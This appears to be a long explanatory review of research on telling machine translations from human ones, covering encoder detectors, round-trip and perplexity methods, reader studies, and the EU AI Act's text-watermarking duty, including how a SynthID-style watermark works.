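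For each example, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct label. If the detector gives "machine" a probability of 0.6 for a sentence that DeepL translated, the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The program adjusts the whole network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

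Van der Werff and colleagues compared six encoders. The best, DeBERTa-v3, was right for 66.1% of 2,000 test sentences, 11 points better than counting words. A year later, in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023) tested whether such a detector learns signs of machine translation in general or only the traces left by German. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on Google's translations from German, then tested it on Google's translations from German and other languages. It scored 65.6% for German, 70.8% for Finnish, 70.3% for Lithuanian, 68.6% for Kazakh, 63.5% for Russian and 58.5% for Chinese.

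Koppel and Ordan's classifier, which had to separate translations from originals, did badly when the source language changed to Finnish. One likely reason the detector here did better is that it compares human and machine translations from the same language. Traces of Finnish appear in both, so they neither help nor mislead the detector much.

Yemanberhan and colleagues trained two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on about 110,000 English and Spanish sentences from EU legal documents, half translated by humans and half by four open models. The detectors received the translations without the source text. The test sets also included translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Afrikaans and Swahili, the researchers trained separate detectors on 3,000 examples per language. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall on human translations and recall on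 machine translations. A passage is a run of neighbouring sentences, usually two to five, of up to 300 tokens.

| Test texts | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversational | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, EU law | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
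| Afrikaans, general | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Swahili, general | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |

The 97% for Afrikaans comes from a test with only the four systems that had supplied the training data, and detectors do worse on systems they have not seen. The best English result, 86%, is an average of different results for machine and human translations. XLM-R caught 99% of the medical passages translated by the four training systems and 93% of those translated by the other three. For the average to be 86%, it must have recognised only about 76% of the human translations, so it wrongly flagged roughly one in four as machine translation.

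### Why longer passages help

A detector can use a longer text to combine evidence from many sentences. When van der Werff and colleagues ran their sentence detector on every sentence of an article and took the majority label, accuracy on DeepL's translations rose from 66.1% to 72.5%. The test articles averaged about 14 sentences. If the detector's mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 13 sentences would be right about 89% of the time. Its mistakes must therefore tend to cluster in the same articles, perhaps because one translator's habits run through a whole article.

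Translation systems have mostly learned from single sentences, and some of their faults show only when several sentences are read together. An encoder that reads the whole article at once can use these faults as evidence. In the 2022 experiment, Longformer, an encoder designed for long texts, scored 82.0% on articles translated by DeepL but only 63.2% on those translated by Google. The test had just 145 source articles, and the DeepL result varied by about seven points between training runs.

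With so few articles to learn from, the order of training matters. Chichirau and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 first on sentences and then on whole articles, which gave 81.1% on Google's translations from German, compared with 62.6% when they trained it on articles alone.

Yemanberhan's team had far more data. Longer passages helped mDeBERTa in every test, but they lowered XLM-R's score on English legal texts from 71% to 66%. Most detectors would still have a much better chance of classifying the Polish author's thirty sentences correctly than a two-line reply.

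### Why the source text helps

A detector trained on many source texts and their translations can learn how closely machines and people usually follow the source. For example, DeepL translated the German *Jury* as "jury", where the human translator wrote "judging panel", and this was one of the words that identified the translation as DeepL's. "Jury" is correct English, so a detector given only the translation has little reason to flag it. A detector that also has the German can identify "jury" as the closest equivalent.

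Chichirau and colleagues gave the encoder the German source sentence along with the English translation. This requires a multilingual encoder, and mDeBERTa's accuracy on the development set (the data used to tune a detector before the final test) rose from 70.4% with the English alone to 74.9% with both. On the final test, mDeBERTa with both texts reached 72.3%, against 65.6% for DeBERTa-v3, the best detector using English alone. With whole articles, and training data from Russian and Chinese as well as German, accuracy was 88.7%. The source text did not help with translations from Chinese, where DeBERTa-v3 reached 75.4% without it and mDeBERTa 68.0% with it.

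The Polish author could run such a detector on the post, and so could an editor who had asked for the original.

### Translating the text again

Another approach is to run a suspect text through a translation system and see how much it changes. In *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation* (2021), Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues translated English texts into another language and back. They expected an original text to change more than one the system had already translated, which should come back nearly unchanged because it already uses the wording the system tends to produce.

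In their example, an English commentary contains the phrase "suddenly assumes immense importance". Google's translation of the Russian version has "suddenly take on tremendous significance". When each is translated into Russian and back, both become "suddenly take on great significance". The researchers measured the change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The distance is 1 for the machine translation, because only "tremendous" changed. It is 5 for the original, because four words are new and a comma was lost.

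The comparison works only with the right language and system. When the researchers sent the same two texts through German instead, the original changed by 4 and the machine translation by 6, which would wrongly suggest that the original was the machine translation. They therefore trained a separate encoder for each combination of system and language, using originals and translations, each paired with its round-trip version. To check a new text, they make a round trip with every combination and pick the one with the smallest edit distance. That combination's encoder then classifies the text as an original or a machine translation. The smallest distance identified the right system 93.3% of the time and the right language 85.6%.

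The highest accuracy, 90.2%, was on English film reviews that Google had translated into Russian and back. The reviews averaged 19 words, and accuracy rose with length, from 83% for those under ten words to 97% for those of 30 words or more. Four older methods using hand-made features scored between 52% and 75% on reviews translated the same way. Fourteen people who judged 100 of the reviews were right 53.3% of the time.

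A film review translated there and back has gone through the system twice, while the Polish post has gone through only once. On news sentences translated once, from another language into English, the method reached about 82%. The method also depends on a system producing much the same output every time. Chatbots vary their output, so a round trip through the same chatbot that translated the post might change it a good deal. All these tests also compared machine translations with original English. A human translation might change heavily in a round trip, and the detector would then probably call it an original.

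### Perplexity

To calculate perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model), researchers take the probability of the whole text and correct for its length of T tokens:

perplexity = P(e₁ … e_T | F)^(−1/T)

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 4 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

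The more probable of the two translations of the Polish post's opening line, "Something stupid happened to me yesterday", had an invented probability of 0.19 over six tokens, which gives a perplexity of 0.19^(−1/6), or about 1.32. A human translator might prefer "A silly thing happened to me yesterday". If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.2, "silly" 0.2 and "thing" 0.6, and the last four tokens the same probabilities as before, this sentence has a probability of 0.018 over seven tokens and a perplexity of about 1.77.

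Machine translations score lower because a translation system chooses tokens to which it assigns a high probability. Human translators choose words for tone or rhythm, or to avoid repeating a word from the previous line. A different translation system trained on similar texts will mostly assign high probabilities to the same tokens, so the machine's version will also be easier for it to predict. Wastl and colleagues use a related property to work out which of two texts is the original. They expect a translation to be easier to predict from its original than the original is from its translation, because translating tends to simplify a text.

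### Reading the inside of a translation model

Only DeepL can compute the probability its translation model assigns to each token of a sentence. In *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2025) instead used an open translation model, the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB, as a surrogate. They found that NLLB gave machine translations lower perplexity (higher probability per token) than human ones across language pairs and translation systems.

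Perplexity reduces a sentence to one number, and a plain human translation can have low perplexity too. The researchers therefore built their detector on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token in making its predictions.

1. The source sentence goes into NLLB's encoder.
2. The finished translation goes into the decoder one token at a time, as if NLLB had chosen those tokens itself.
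3. At each token, the detector copies the numbers from the tenth of the decoder's 24 layers.
4. A small classifier converts these lists into a probability that a person translated the sentence.

The researchers trained only the small classifier on the labelled examples and left NLLB unchanged. They chose the tenth layer because it gave the highest average accuracy on the development data, 72.9%, compared with 58.7% for the numbers that enter the first layer.

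The detector was trained and tested on WMT news sentences, with 685 to 8,242 source sentences for training, depending on the language pair. The table compares it with mDeBERTa and with LLMixtic, which came first among 125 entries in a 2024 contest for detecting AI-written text. All figures are for single sentences, and guessing would give 50%.

| Translation | LLMixtic | mDeBERTa, translation only | mDeBERTa with source | Surrogate detector |
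|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, Google | 49.5% | 64.0% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Russian to English, Google | 49.2% | 59.1% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| English to German, Tower | 53.9% | 56.1% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| German to Spanish, MADLAD | 55.9% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| Spanish to German, Opus | 50.4% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 77.3% |

García-Romero and colleagues retrained LLMixtic on their own data, but it still did little better than guessing. They suggest that machine translations may differ too much from other AI text, or that LLMixtic needs more training data. A detector that works on chatbot essays may therefore not work on translations.

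The surrogate's advantage is largest where neither language is English. The researchers say this is partly because English predominates in mDeBERTa's training data, while NLLB learned to translate directly between many other languages. Training one detector on several language pairs at once raised the best result to 82.7%, for MADLAD's translations from German to Spanish.

The evidence is narrower for the kind of software that translated the Polish post. Tower, a language model tuned for translation, is the only system in the main tests with a general-purpose design. In five of the six language pairs, its output was the hardest for the surrogate detector to recognise. Training on Tower's German-to-Spanish translations was also unstable, and one of three runs ended at 51%. The researchers tested only news, and only one sentence at a time.

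### Telling translations from originals

The highest recent score for English belongs to a detector for a different task. Wein and colleagues fine-tuned recent pre-trained models, at several text lengths, to tell English originals from translations into English. The 94% they reached is a macro F1. For each class, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of texts given a label that deserve it:

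F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. For example, Claude Opus 4's recall on the EU legal texts was 23% for machine translations and 74% for human ones. With equal numbers of each, its F1 would be 31% for machine translations and 59% for human ones, giving a macro F1 of 45%.

Wein's team then used interpretability techniques, which trace a model's decision back to features of the text, and found that the detector relied on a collection of linguistic features rather than a single one. Several of these matched what translation scholars had predicted. The pre-trained models had already picked up these features before any fine-tuning, which helps explain why encoders need only a few thousand labelled examples. People seem to miss the same signs. In an earlier experiment, *Human Raters Cannot Distinguish English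 Translations from Original English Texts* (Wein, 2023), raters could not tell the two apart, whatever their native language or the source language, and often disagreed with one another.

A detector of this kind shows only whether a text is a translation, so it would also flag a human translator's work. The 2022 experiment confirms that telling human from machine translations is a separate task. About half of the WMT sentences were first written in English, so their "human" version is an original. When van der Werff and colleagues trained a detector only on those sentences, its accuracy at telling human from machine translations fell from 66.3% to 59.5%.

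Someone with only the English text of the Polish post would need to work out whether it was translated and, if so, whether a machine translated it. They could first run a detector for translations and then one for machine translations. If the first caught 94% of translated posts and the second caught 80% of the machine-translated ones, the pair would catch about 75% of machine-translated posts, assuming that their errors were independent. Both van der Werff's and Chichirau's teams proposed instead using a single classifier to sort texts into originals, human translations and machine translations.

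The best results below come from different languages, text lengths and translation systems, so a higher percentage does not mean a better method.

| Method | What it needs for each text | What it separates | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (van der Werff and colleagues) | The translation | Human and machine translations | 64.8%, whole articles by Google |
| Encoder, translation only (Yemanberhan and colleagues) | The translation, preferably several sentences | Human and machine translations | 97% balanced accuracy in Afrikaans; 86% in English |
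| Encoder with source (Chichirau and colleagues) | The translation and its source | Human and machine translations | 88.7%, whole articles from German |
| Round trip (Nguyen-Son and colleagues) | The text and access to the likely translation systems | Originals and machine translations | 90.2%, reviews translated there and back; about 82% translated once |
| Surrogate model (García-Romero and colleagues) | The translation, its source and an open translation model | Human and machine translations | 82.7%, single sentences from German to Spanish |
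| Translation detector (Wein and colleagues) | The text | Originals and translations of any kind | 94% macro F1, English |

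## The view that good machine translation cannot be reliably detected

Researchers usually test a detector on output from the same translation systems it was trained on, and some also give it the source text. Sceptics point out that readers of the Polish post have only the English text and don't know which system produced it. Sceptics also expect the remaining signs of machine translation to fade as the systems improve.

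By at least one measure, machine translation has caught up with professional translators. In the WMT competitions, annotators mark the errors in each translation, and *REBEAL* (2026) uses these marks to rank the human reference translations alongside the competing systems. In 2022 and 2023 the human references came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 they came 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th.

But a machine translation can rank above a person's and still be recognisable. One sign of human work in van der Werff and colleagues' data was a misspelled football club name, so a text with too few mistakes could also look suspicious.

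### The November 2026 study

Yemanberhan and colleagues supply most of the evidence for the sceptical view. They collected human translations of EU legislation, World Health Organization medical material and everyday conversation. For Afrikaans and Swahili, which have far less text for models to learn from than English and Spanish, they used the conversational set and a general translation benchmark. Software then translated the same source sentences.

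The machine translations in the training data came from four open systems, the small language models Qwen, Llama and Gemma and the dedicated translation system NLLB. Three commercial systems, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated only test texts in English and Spanish. The English and Spanish encoders were trained only on EU legislation, so their training data did not include medical or conversational texts either.

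The researchers also asked the three commercial models to act as detectors. The prompt told the model that it was an expert and that the text was a translation, and asked it to answer "human" or "machine" with a confidence figure for each. The first number in each table cell is the share of machine translations the model correctly flagged, and the second is the share of human translations it wrongly flagged.

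| Test texts | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | 23% / 26% | 16% / 32% | 20% / 26% |
| English, medical | 16% / 10% | 17% / 14% | 15% / 12% |
| English, conversational | 30% / 17% | 21% / 20% | 14% / 20% |
| Spanish, EU law | 60% / 12% | 58% / 16% | 57% / 14% |
| Spanish, medical | 59% / 18% | 56% / 21% | 58% / 18% |
| Afrikaans, general | 31% / 18% | 23% / 22% | 26% / 20% |
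| Afrikaans, conversational | 33% / 19% | 25% / 21% | 24% / 20% |
| Swahili, general | 27% / 23% | 25% / 27% | 14% / 25% |
| Swahili, conversational | 37% / 17% | 46% / 23% | 38% / 20% |

Yemanberhan and colleagues are too generous in describing these models as reliable at recognising human translations on the basis of a recall between 0.68 and 0.90. A program that always answered "human" would have a recall of 1.00, and the models came close to doing that in English, where they flagged only 14% to 30% of machine translations. On English legal texts, all three flagged a larger share of human translations than of machine ones, so a flag there was weak evidence that a person had done the translation.

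Machine translations into Spanish were much easier to detect, with 56% to 60% flagged and few false positives. Models writing worse Spanish than English, and so leaving more traces in it, doesn't seem to explain this, because Afrikaans and Swahili should then have been easier still, and they weren't.

Adding examples to the prompt didn't help either. When the researchers included three human and three machine translations, all labelled, Claude's recall on Spanish legal texts fell from 0.60 to 0.36 for machine translations and from 0.88 to 0.65 for human ones. The new figures average about 0.5, which is what guessing would give. Results that change this much with the prompt are hard to rely on, although they may also mean a better prompt exists. The researchers leave prompts with longer passages to future work.

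### A thousand Spanish texts

Just asking a model works best for Spanish. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 Spanish texts, 100 machine translations and 900 human ones, and Claude does as well on them as it did on EU legislation when given no examples.

- Of the 100 machine translations, it flags 100 × 0.60 = 60.
- Of the 900 human translations, it wrongly flags 900 × 0.12 = 108.
- It flags 168 texts in all, and 60 of them (36%) really are machine translations.

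The check passes 832 texts, 40 of which are machine translations. A text that passes therefore has a 95% chance of being a human translation, up from 90% before the check.

The same arithmetic works for any detector. Take the odds that a text is a machine translation before the test, and multiply them by the recall for machine translations divided by the false positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

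If a detector flags 60% of machine translations and 12% of human ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is a machine translation by 0.60 / 0.12 = 5. When one in ten of a publisher's texts is a machine translation, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, so a flag has a 36% chance of being right. If half of 1,000 texts were machine translations, the same detector would flag 300 correctly and 60 wrongly, and 83% of its flags would be right. The publisher usually doesn't know the proportion, and so doesn't know how likely a flag is to be right.

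If one text in ten is a machine translation, a detector must flag machine translations at 81 times the rate of human ones for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. With a recall of 0.90, it could wrongly flag only about 1.1% of human translations. Some uses don't require such a strict standard. Someone cleaning up training data may accept losing 108 good translations to remove 60 bad ones, but an editor about to confront a translator needs a detector that comes close to meeting it.

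### Unfamiliar systems and subjects

On passages, the fine-tuned encoders catch many more machine translations than the prompted models do, but they also wrongly flag many more human ones.

| Test texts | Encoder | Flagged, four systems seen in training | Flagged, three unseen systems | Human translations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | mDeBERTa | 94% | 85% | 29% |
| | XLM-R | 62% | 54% | 26% |
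| English, medical | mDeBERTa | 84% | 75% | 33% |
| | XLM-R | 99% | 93% | 25% |
| English, conversational | mDeBERTa | 74% | 65% | 19% |
| | XLM-R | 99% | 92% | 36% |
| Spanish, EU law | mDeBERTa | 76% | 66% | 34% |
| | XLM-R | 81% | 71% | 23% |
| Spanish, medical | mDeBERTa | 87% | 76% | 26% |
| | XLM-R | 94% | 82% | 29% |

With both encoders, on all five test sets, and for single sentences as well as passages, the unseen commercial systems were harder to catch, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Longer passages hardly narrowed the gap, which averaged about 10 points for sentences and 9 for passages. (The main text of the paper describes averages over three training runs and the appendix a single run, so differences of a few points between encoders don't mean much.)

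If the publisher ran XLM-R on the 1,000 Spanish texts and it performed as it did on legal passages, it would flag about 77 of the 100 machine translations and 203 of the 900 human ones. It would catch more machine translations than Claude, but only 27% of the texts it flagged would be machine translations.

Unfamiliar subjects caused a different problem. The paper's abstract mentions a sharp drop in recall for machine translations, but the figures in its appendix show that, in English, recall fell more for human translations. On single legal sentences, both encoders correctly identified about 60% of the human translations. On medical sentences, mDeBERTa identified 37% and XLM-R 33%. Each flagged 69% of the medical machine translations, so they labelled about two thirds of all the medical sentences as machine-made. The encoders had probably learned what EU translators sound like and mistook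 other kinds of human English for machine translation.

García-Romero and colleagues found that detection depends on the type of translation system. They trained detectors on translations by MADLAD or Opus, two dedicated systems, in four language pairs that did not have English as the target. They then tested the detectors on two systems missing from the training data. Their surrogate detector scored between 73% and 80% on M2M, a dedicated system from 2021, but between 58% and 65% on Tower, a language model. A detector trained on dedicated systems may therefore recognise other dedicated systems but fail on chatbots, which the Polish author used.

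### Quality and detectability

The claim that good machine translation is harder to detect than bad is older than chatbots, and Yemanberhan and colleagues tested it. They scored each machine translation with COMET, a program that estimates quality by comparing a translation with the source and a human translation, and sorted the translations into three groups by score. The table shows the share of machine translations that each detector caught. The prompted models had the six labelled examples in their prompts.

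| Detector | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 25% | 16% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| mDeBERTa, passages | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, passages | 82% | 80% | 83% |

The claim holds for the prompted models. Claude flagged 17% of the best machine translations and, in the same setting, wrongly flagged 17% to 35% of human translations, depending on the test. The models seem to have looked for mistakes and labelled a text human when they found none.

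On passages, mDeBERTa's recall fell steeply as translation quality rose (the correlation between COMET score and detection was −0.62), whereas XLM-R detected the best translations as often as the worst. Quality did not affect either encoder's recall on single sentences. So some traces of machine translation have little to do with errors, and the strict sceptical view, that a good enough translation leaves nothing to detect, is wrong for the systems in this test. In English, however, XLM-R also flagged at least a quarter of the human translations as machine translations.

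There are two reasons for caution about the trend. The groups mix languages, subjects and systems, so the low-quality group could contain many Swahili translations by small models, and part of the effect could be a difference between languages. COMET also scores a translation partly on its resemblance to the human one, which is likely part of the reason high-scoring translations are hard to tell from human ones.

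### Whether readers can tell

In the older experiments, which used short film reviews and single paragraphs of *Pinocchio*, readers did little better than guessing. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave readers much longer texts and used models from 2026.

The researchers chose 15 novels in French, Polish and Japanese whose professional English translations had come out in 2025 or 2026, so the models were less likely to have learned them already. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a style guide for each book, GPT-5.4 translated the book in pieces, and the two models then reviewed and revised the draft. Fifteen avid fiction readers each read about the first 8,000 words of two books in both translations, without knowing which was which.

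After reading one version, readers correctly identified its origin in 34 of 60 cases. After reading both, they picked out the machine translation in 17 of 30. With only 30 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 75%, so readers may have a modest ability to recognise machine translation, but not a dependable one. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 8 of the 20 guesses they were "very" or "extremely" sure about were wrong.

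In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. All 17 correct guesses came from people who preferred the professional translation, and all 11 who preferred the machine's version thought a person had written it. In one of the two exceptions, the reader preferred the professional translation but attributed it to a machine because of its em dashes. The popular theory that AI avoids swearing was no more helpful. Literal phrasing and clumsy sentences were somewhat better clues. Of the 17 readers who guessed correctly, 6 mentioned literal phrasing, compared with 3 of the 13 who guessed wrong.

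The readers noticed differences in quality. After a day's break they compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, and preferred the professional translation in 522 of 772 judgements (68%). They also marked more than twice as much poor wording in the machine's version (101 words per 1,000, against 43). They were not asked to guess again. If they had kept assuming that the version they preferred was the human one, they would have been right about two thirds of the time, but only because they had a human translation of the same page to compare with.

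This also casts doubt on COMET as a measure of quality, at least for fiction. Ferstler and colleagues ran three automatic quality measures on the same passages, including COMET-KIWI, a relative of COMET, and the machine's version scored higher on all three. The translations in the "high quality" group above are the ones a program scored highly, and a careful reader might rate them lower.

Machine translations into languages other than English were easier to spot. In a small follow-up, five native speakers read professional and machine translations of a Japanese novel into Spanish, French or Polish, or of a Polish novel into Japanese. Four of them identified the machine translation. A Polish reader was certain after about a tenth of the text. Where the professional had written *nekrolog* ("obituary"), the machine had *prasowe artykuły pośmiertne* ("posthumous press articles"). Five readers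 and two books are too few to establish much, and four of the five readers were researchers or volunteers. Still, the result is consistent with the prompted models' better performance in Spanish and suggests the sceptical view is strongest for English.

### Post-editing

The translations discussed so far were made by either a human or a machine, but many translators post-edit machine output, and the Polish author might too. Yemanberhan and colleagues cite earlier work by Toral, who found that post-edited translations have exaggerated translationese and can resemble machine translation more than unaided human translations do.

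They also admit that they couldn't check whether some of their "human" translations had begun as machine output. If some had, the encoders learned partly from wrong labels, and some of the apparent false positives were in fact machine drafts. The false positive rates of 19% to 36% could then be too high, by an unknown amount.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) provides further evidence that post-edited text differs from unaided translation. It describes a language model that scores translations without a human reference. Ranked by these scores, post-edited translations came first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had made from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. Post-editing may produce more polished text, or the model may give higher scores to translations that stay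 close to the structure of the source, as corrected machine output tends to, and lower scores to the freer choices of someone working from scratch.

If the second explanation is right, detectors that use the source text would tend to flag post-edited work, since closeness to the source is one sign they can learn. None of these studies ran a detector on translations known to be post-edited. Such a test would also be hard to score. If the Polish author rewrote half of the model's sentences, neither "human translation" nor "machine translation" would describe the result, but a detector with only those two labels has to choose one.

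### Where specialised detectors do better

Defenders of detection can fairly object that the sceptics' worst figures come from single sentences and from general models not trained for the task. Across the nine test sets that Yemanberhan and colleagues used, the average balanced accuracy of mDeBERTa rose from 63% on sentences to 78% on passages, and that of XLM-R from 63% to 79%.

The strongest results are in Afrikaans, where mDeBERTa caught 98% of machine-translated passages in the general benchmark and wrongly flagged only 4% of human ones. In the publisher's example, such a detector would flag 132 of the 1,000 texts, 98 of them (74%) correctly. mDeBERTa did nearly as well on conversational Afrikaans, a kind of text missing from its training data, with a balanced accuracy of 94%. This doesn't carry over to every language with little training data, since the same type of encoder reached only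 62% on conversational Swahili. The tests in these two languages used only the four open systems from the training data, so there is no evidence about how well the detectors would catch a commercial chatbot's Afrikaans.

The source text also helps detection, as Chichirau and colleagues' tests on news articles showed. A publisher checking commissioned translations has the originals and long texts, and may have a fair idea of which software a translator would use. It could also train a detector on translations from all the likely systems. García-Romero and colleagues tried this with their surrogate detector. For translations from German to English, one detector trained on three systems was within a point of the detectors trained on each system alone. From English to German, however, training on all three lowered accuracy on MADLAD's translations from 72% to 66%. A publisher would therefore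 have to test each language pair separately.

Readers of a forum post in English are in a much worse position, and newer models may make detection even harder for them. The commercial translations that Yemanberhan and colleagues tested all came from 2025 models. Ferstler and colleagues used 2026 models, but tested only human readers on them, not classifiers. Griebel and Underwood tested a classifier on one 2026 system, Google's small TranslateGemma, and found its translations easier to recognise than human ones. But their classifier separated translations from original novels, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot's translation can be told from a human translator's. Newer models might also be better than the 2025 ones at detecting machine translation when asked, but that is untested too.

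Commercial AI detectors don't solve this problem, because they treat translation as a minor form of help. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), a description of a widely sold detector by the company that makes it, lists translation with spelling corrections as light AI assistance that leaves a text's ideas unchanged. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a later version on 600 academic texts translated by Google Translate. The detector flagged one text (0.17%), which the company counts as a false positive because it regards the texts as human writing. The result might differ for a chatbot's translations. According to Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the company's October 2026 documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

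## The view that AI companies should mark the text they generate

Style is an uncertain guide to where a text came from, but the company that runs a model knows that its software produced the English version of the Polish post. Supporters of marking at the source want the company to record that fact in the text when it translates the post, so that nobody has to work it out from sentence lengths and connectives.

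A mark doesn't depend on the model's mistakes, so a company can in principle mark the output of its best model as easily as that of its worst. By contrast, the general models that Yemanberhan and colleagues used as detectors missed most of the best machine translations. Marking also makes false positives easier to control. An unfamiliar subject misled the encoders in the same study, but a check for a secret pattern doesn't depend on the subject or the writer, so its designers can calculate how often an unmarked text would match by chance.

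Companies were slow to mark their text voluntarily. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had finished a text watermark about a year earlier but not released it. One insider called the release "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI replied that the method was highly accurate but less effective against wholesale changes to a text, and that it was still researching alternatives. If only one company marks its text, customers who dislike marks have a reason to go elsewhere, which is an argument for requiring every company to do it.

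### The duty in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act puts the duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems. They must ensure that generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A hidden pattern that nobody could check would therefore fall short, because the provider also has to supply a means of detection. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as this is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. That qualification matters a good deal for text, which is harder to mark than a photograph. (The Act also exempts some systems, and whether translation falls under the exemption is a separate dispute.)

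The EU duty to mark AI-generated text took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers had until 2 December for systems already on the EU market, which included most of the chatbots people used that summer. The extension came from an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. As of early December 2026, the duty has applied to these older systems for only a few days.

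The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. Companies still have a practical reason to sign. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission's approval of the Code would create a presumption that companies following it comply with Article 50(2). Other companies may choose their own methods but would have less legal certainty.

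### What the Code requires for text

For most kinds of content, signatories must mark it in two ways. One is digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident note in the file that AI generated or changed the content. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. A Word document or PDF exported from a chatbot needs both. But if the Polish author copies the English from the chat window and pastes it into the forum, there is no file to hold the metadata. Under the Code, this is free-form text and needs only the watermark.

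Text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words, doesn't need a watermark because current techniques often can't mark it with even basic reliability. The drafters expect this threshold to fall. Companies must watermark longer text, even when it is short enough that the watermark works less well than on very long texts. A translated post of thirty sentences would probably need a watermark, but a two-line reply translated by the same model would not.

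Companies may also keep a verbatim log of what their system produces and check a suspect text against it. This would identify even a translation that allowed no choice of words, but it would also mean storing people's translated letters and contracts. The Code therefore makes logging optional, requires companies to give users control over it, and does not accept it as a substitute for marking.

The detector must normally be free, and open to the public if the public may see the content. Companies may restrict access to detectors for watermarks in free-form text, because the results can be misleading. They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society organisations. The restriction is supposed to end when better detectors are available. The drafters judged that detection without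 a mark, which includes the style detectors described in the previous sections, was not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, but companies may offer it as an extra.

Signatories also have to test their marks on texts of different lengths and subjects, and against ordinary changes such as paraphrasing. The Code requires low error rates but doesn't set a figure. Until common benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own tests, subject to review by the authorities. Existing techniques for marking text are promising, according to a study the European Commission (2026) published in May. The study defined a mark's reliability to include how hard it is to forge and how consistently it performs across different kinds of text.

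### How a text watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) starts with the words "The weather today was cold and", which a model could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines the choice, but with the watermark it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi and has a list of all the moves can work out afterwards that the moves came from pi.

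Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The general idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* explains the method with an example sentence.

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual. In the example, "grey" has 0.5, "overcast" 0.3, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05.
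2. The software combines the key, the preceding words (four of them, in Raschka's account) and each possible next word, and computes a series of scores that are each 0 or 1. With three scores per word, "grey" gets 1, 0, 1, "overcast" 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" 1, 0, 0. Real systems use 30 or more.
3. It draws eight candidates according to their probabilities, so likely words can appear several times, and pairs them as in a football cup.
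4. The first score decides the first round, the second score the second, and so on. Ties go to a random winner.

The first round in the example pairs "cloudy" with "grey", "overcast" with "grey", "gloomy" with "overcast", and "grey" with itself. "Grey" beats "overcast" 1 to 0, and the other matches are ties, which "cloudy", "overcast" and "grey" happen to win. In the second round, "grey" ties with "cloudy" and goes through, and "overcast" beats the other "grey". "Grey" wins the final 1 to 0, so the sentence ends in "grey". If the four preceding words were different, the scores would be too, and "overcast" might win.

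Because words with a 1 tend to win, a watermarked text contains more 1s than expected by chance. To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute every word's scores from the words before it, averages them, and compares the result with a threshold. It doesn't need the prompt or the model, and unlike many of the better style detectors, it doesn't need the Polish original.

### How much a translation can carry

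The watermark affects the text only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is right, so the key has no effect there.

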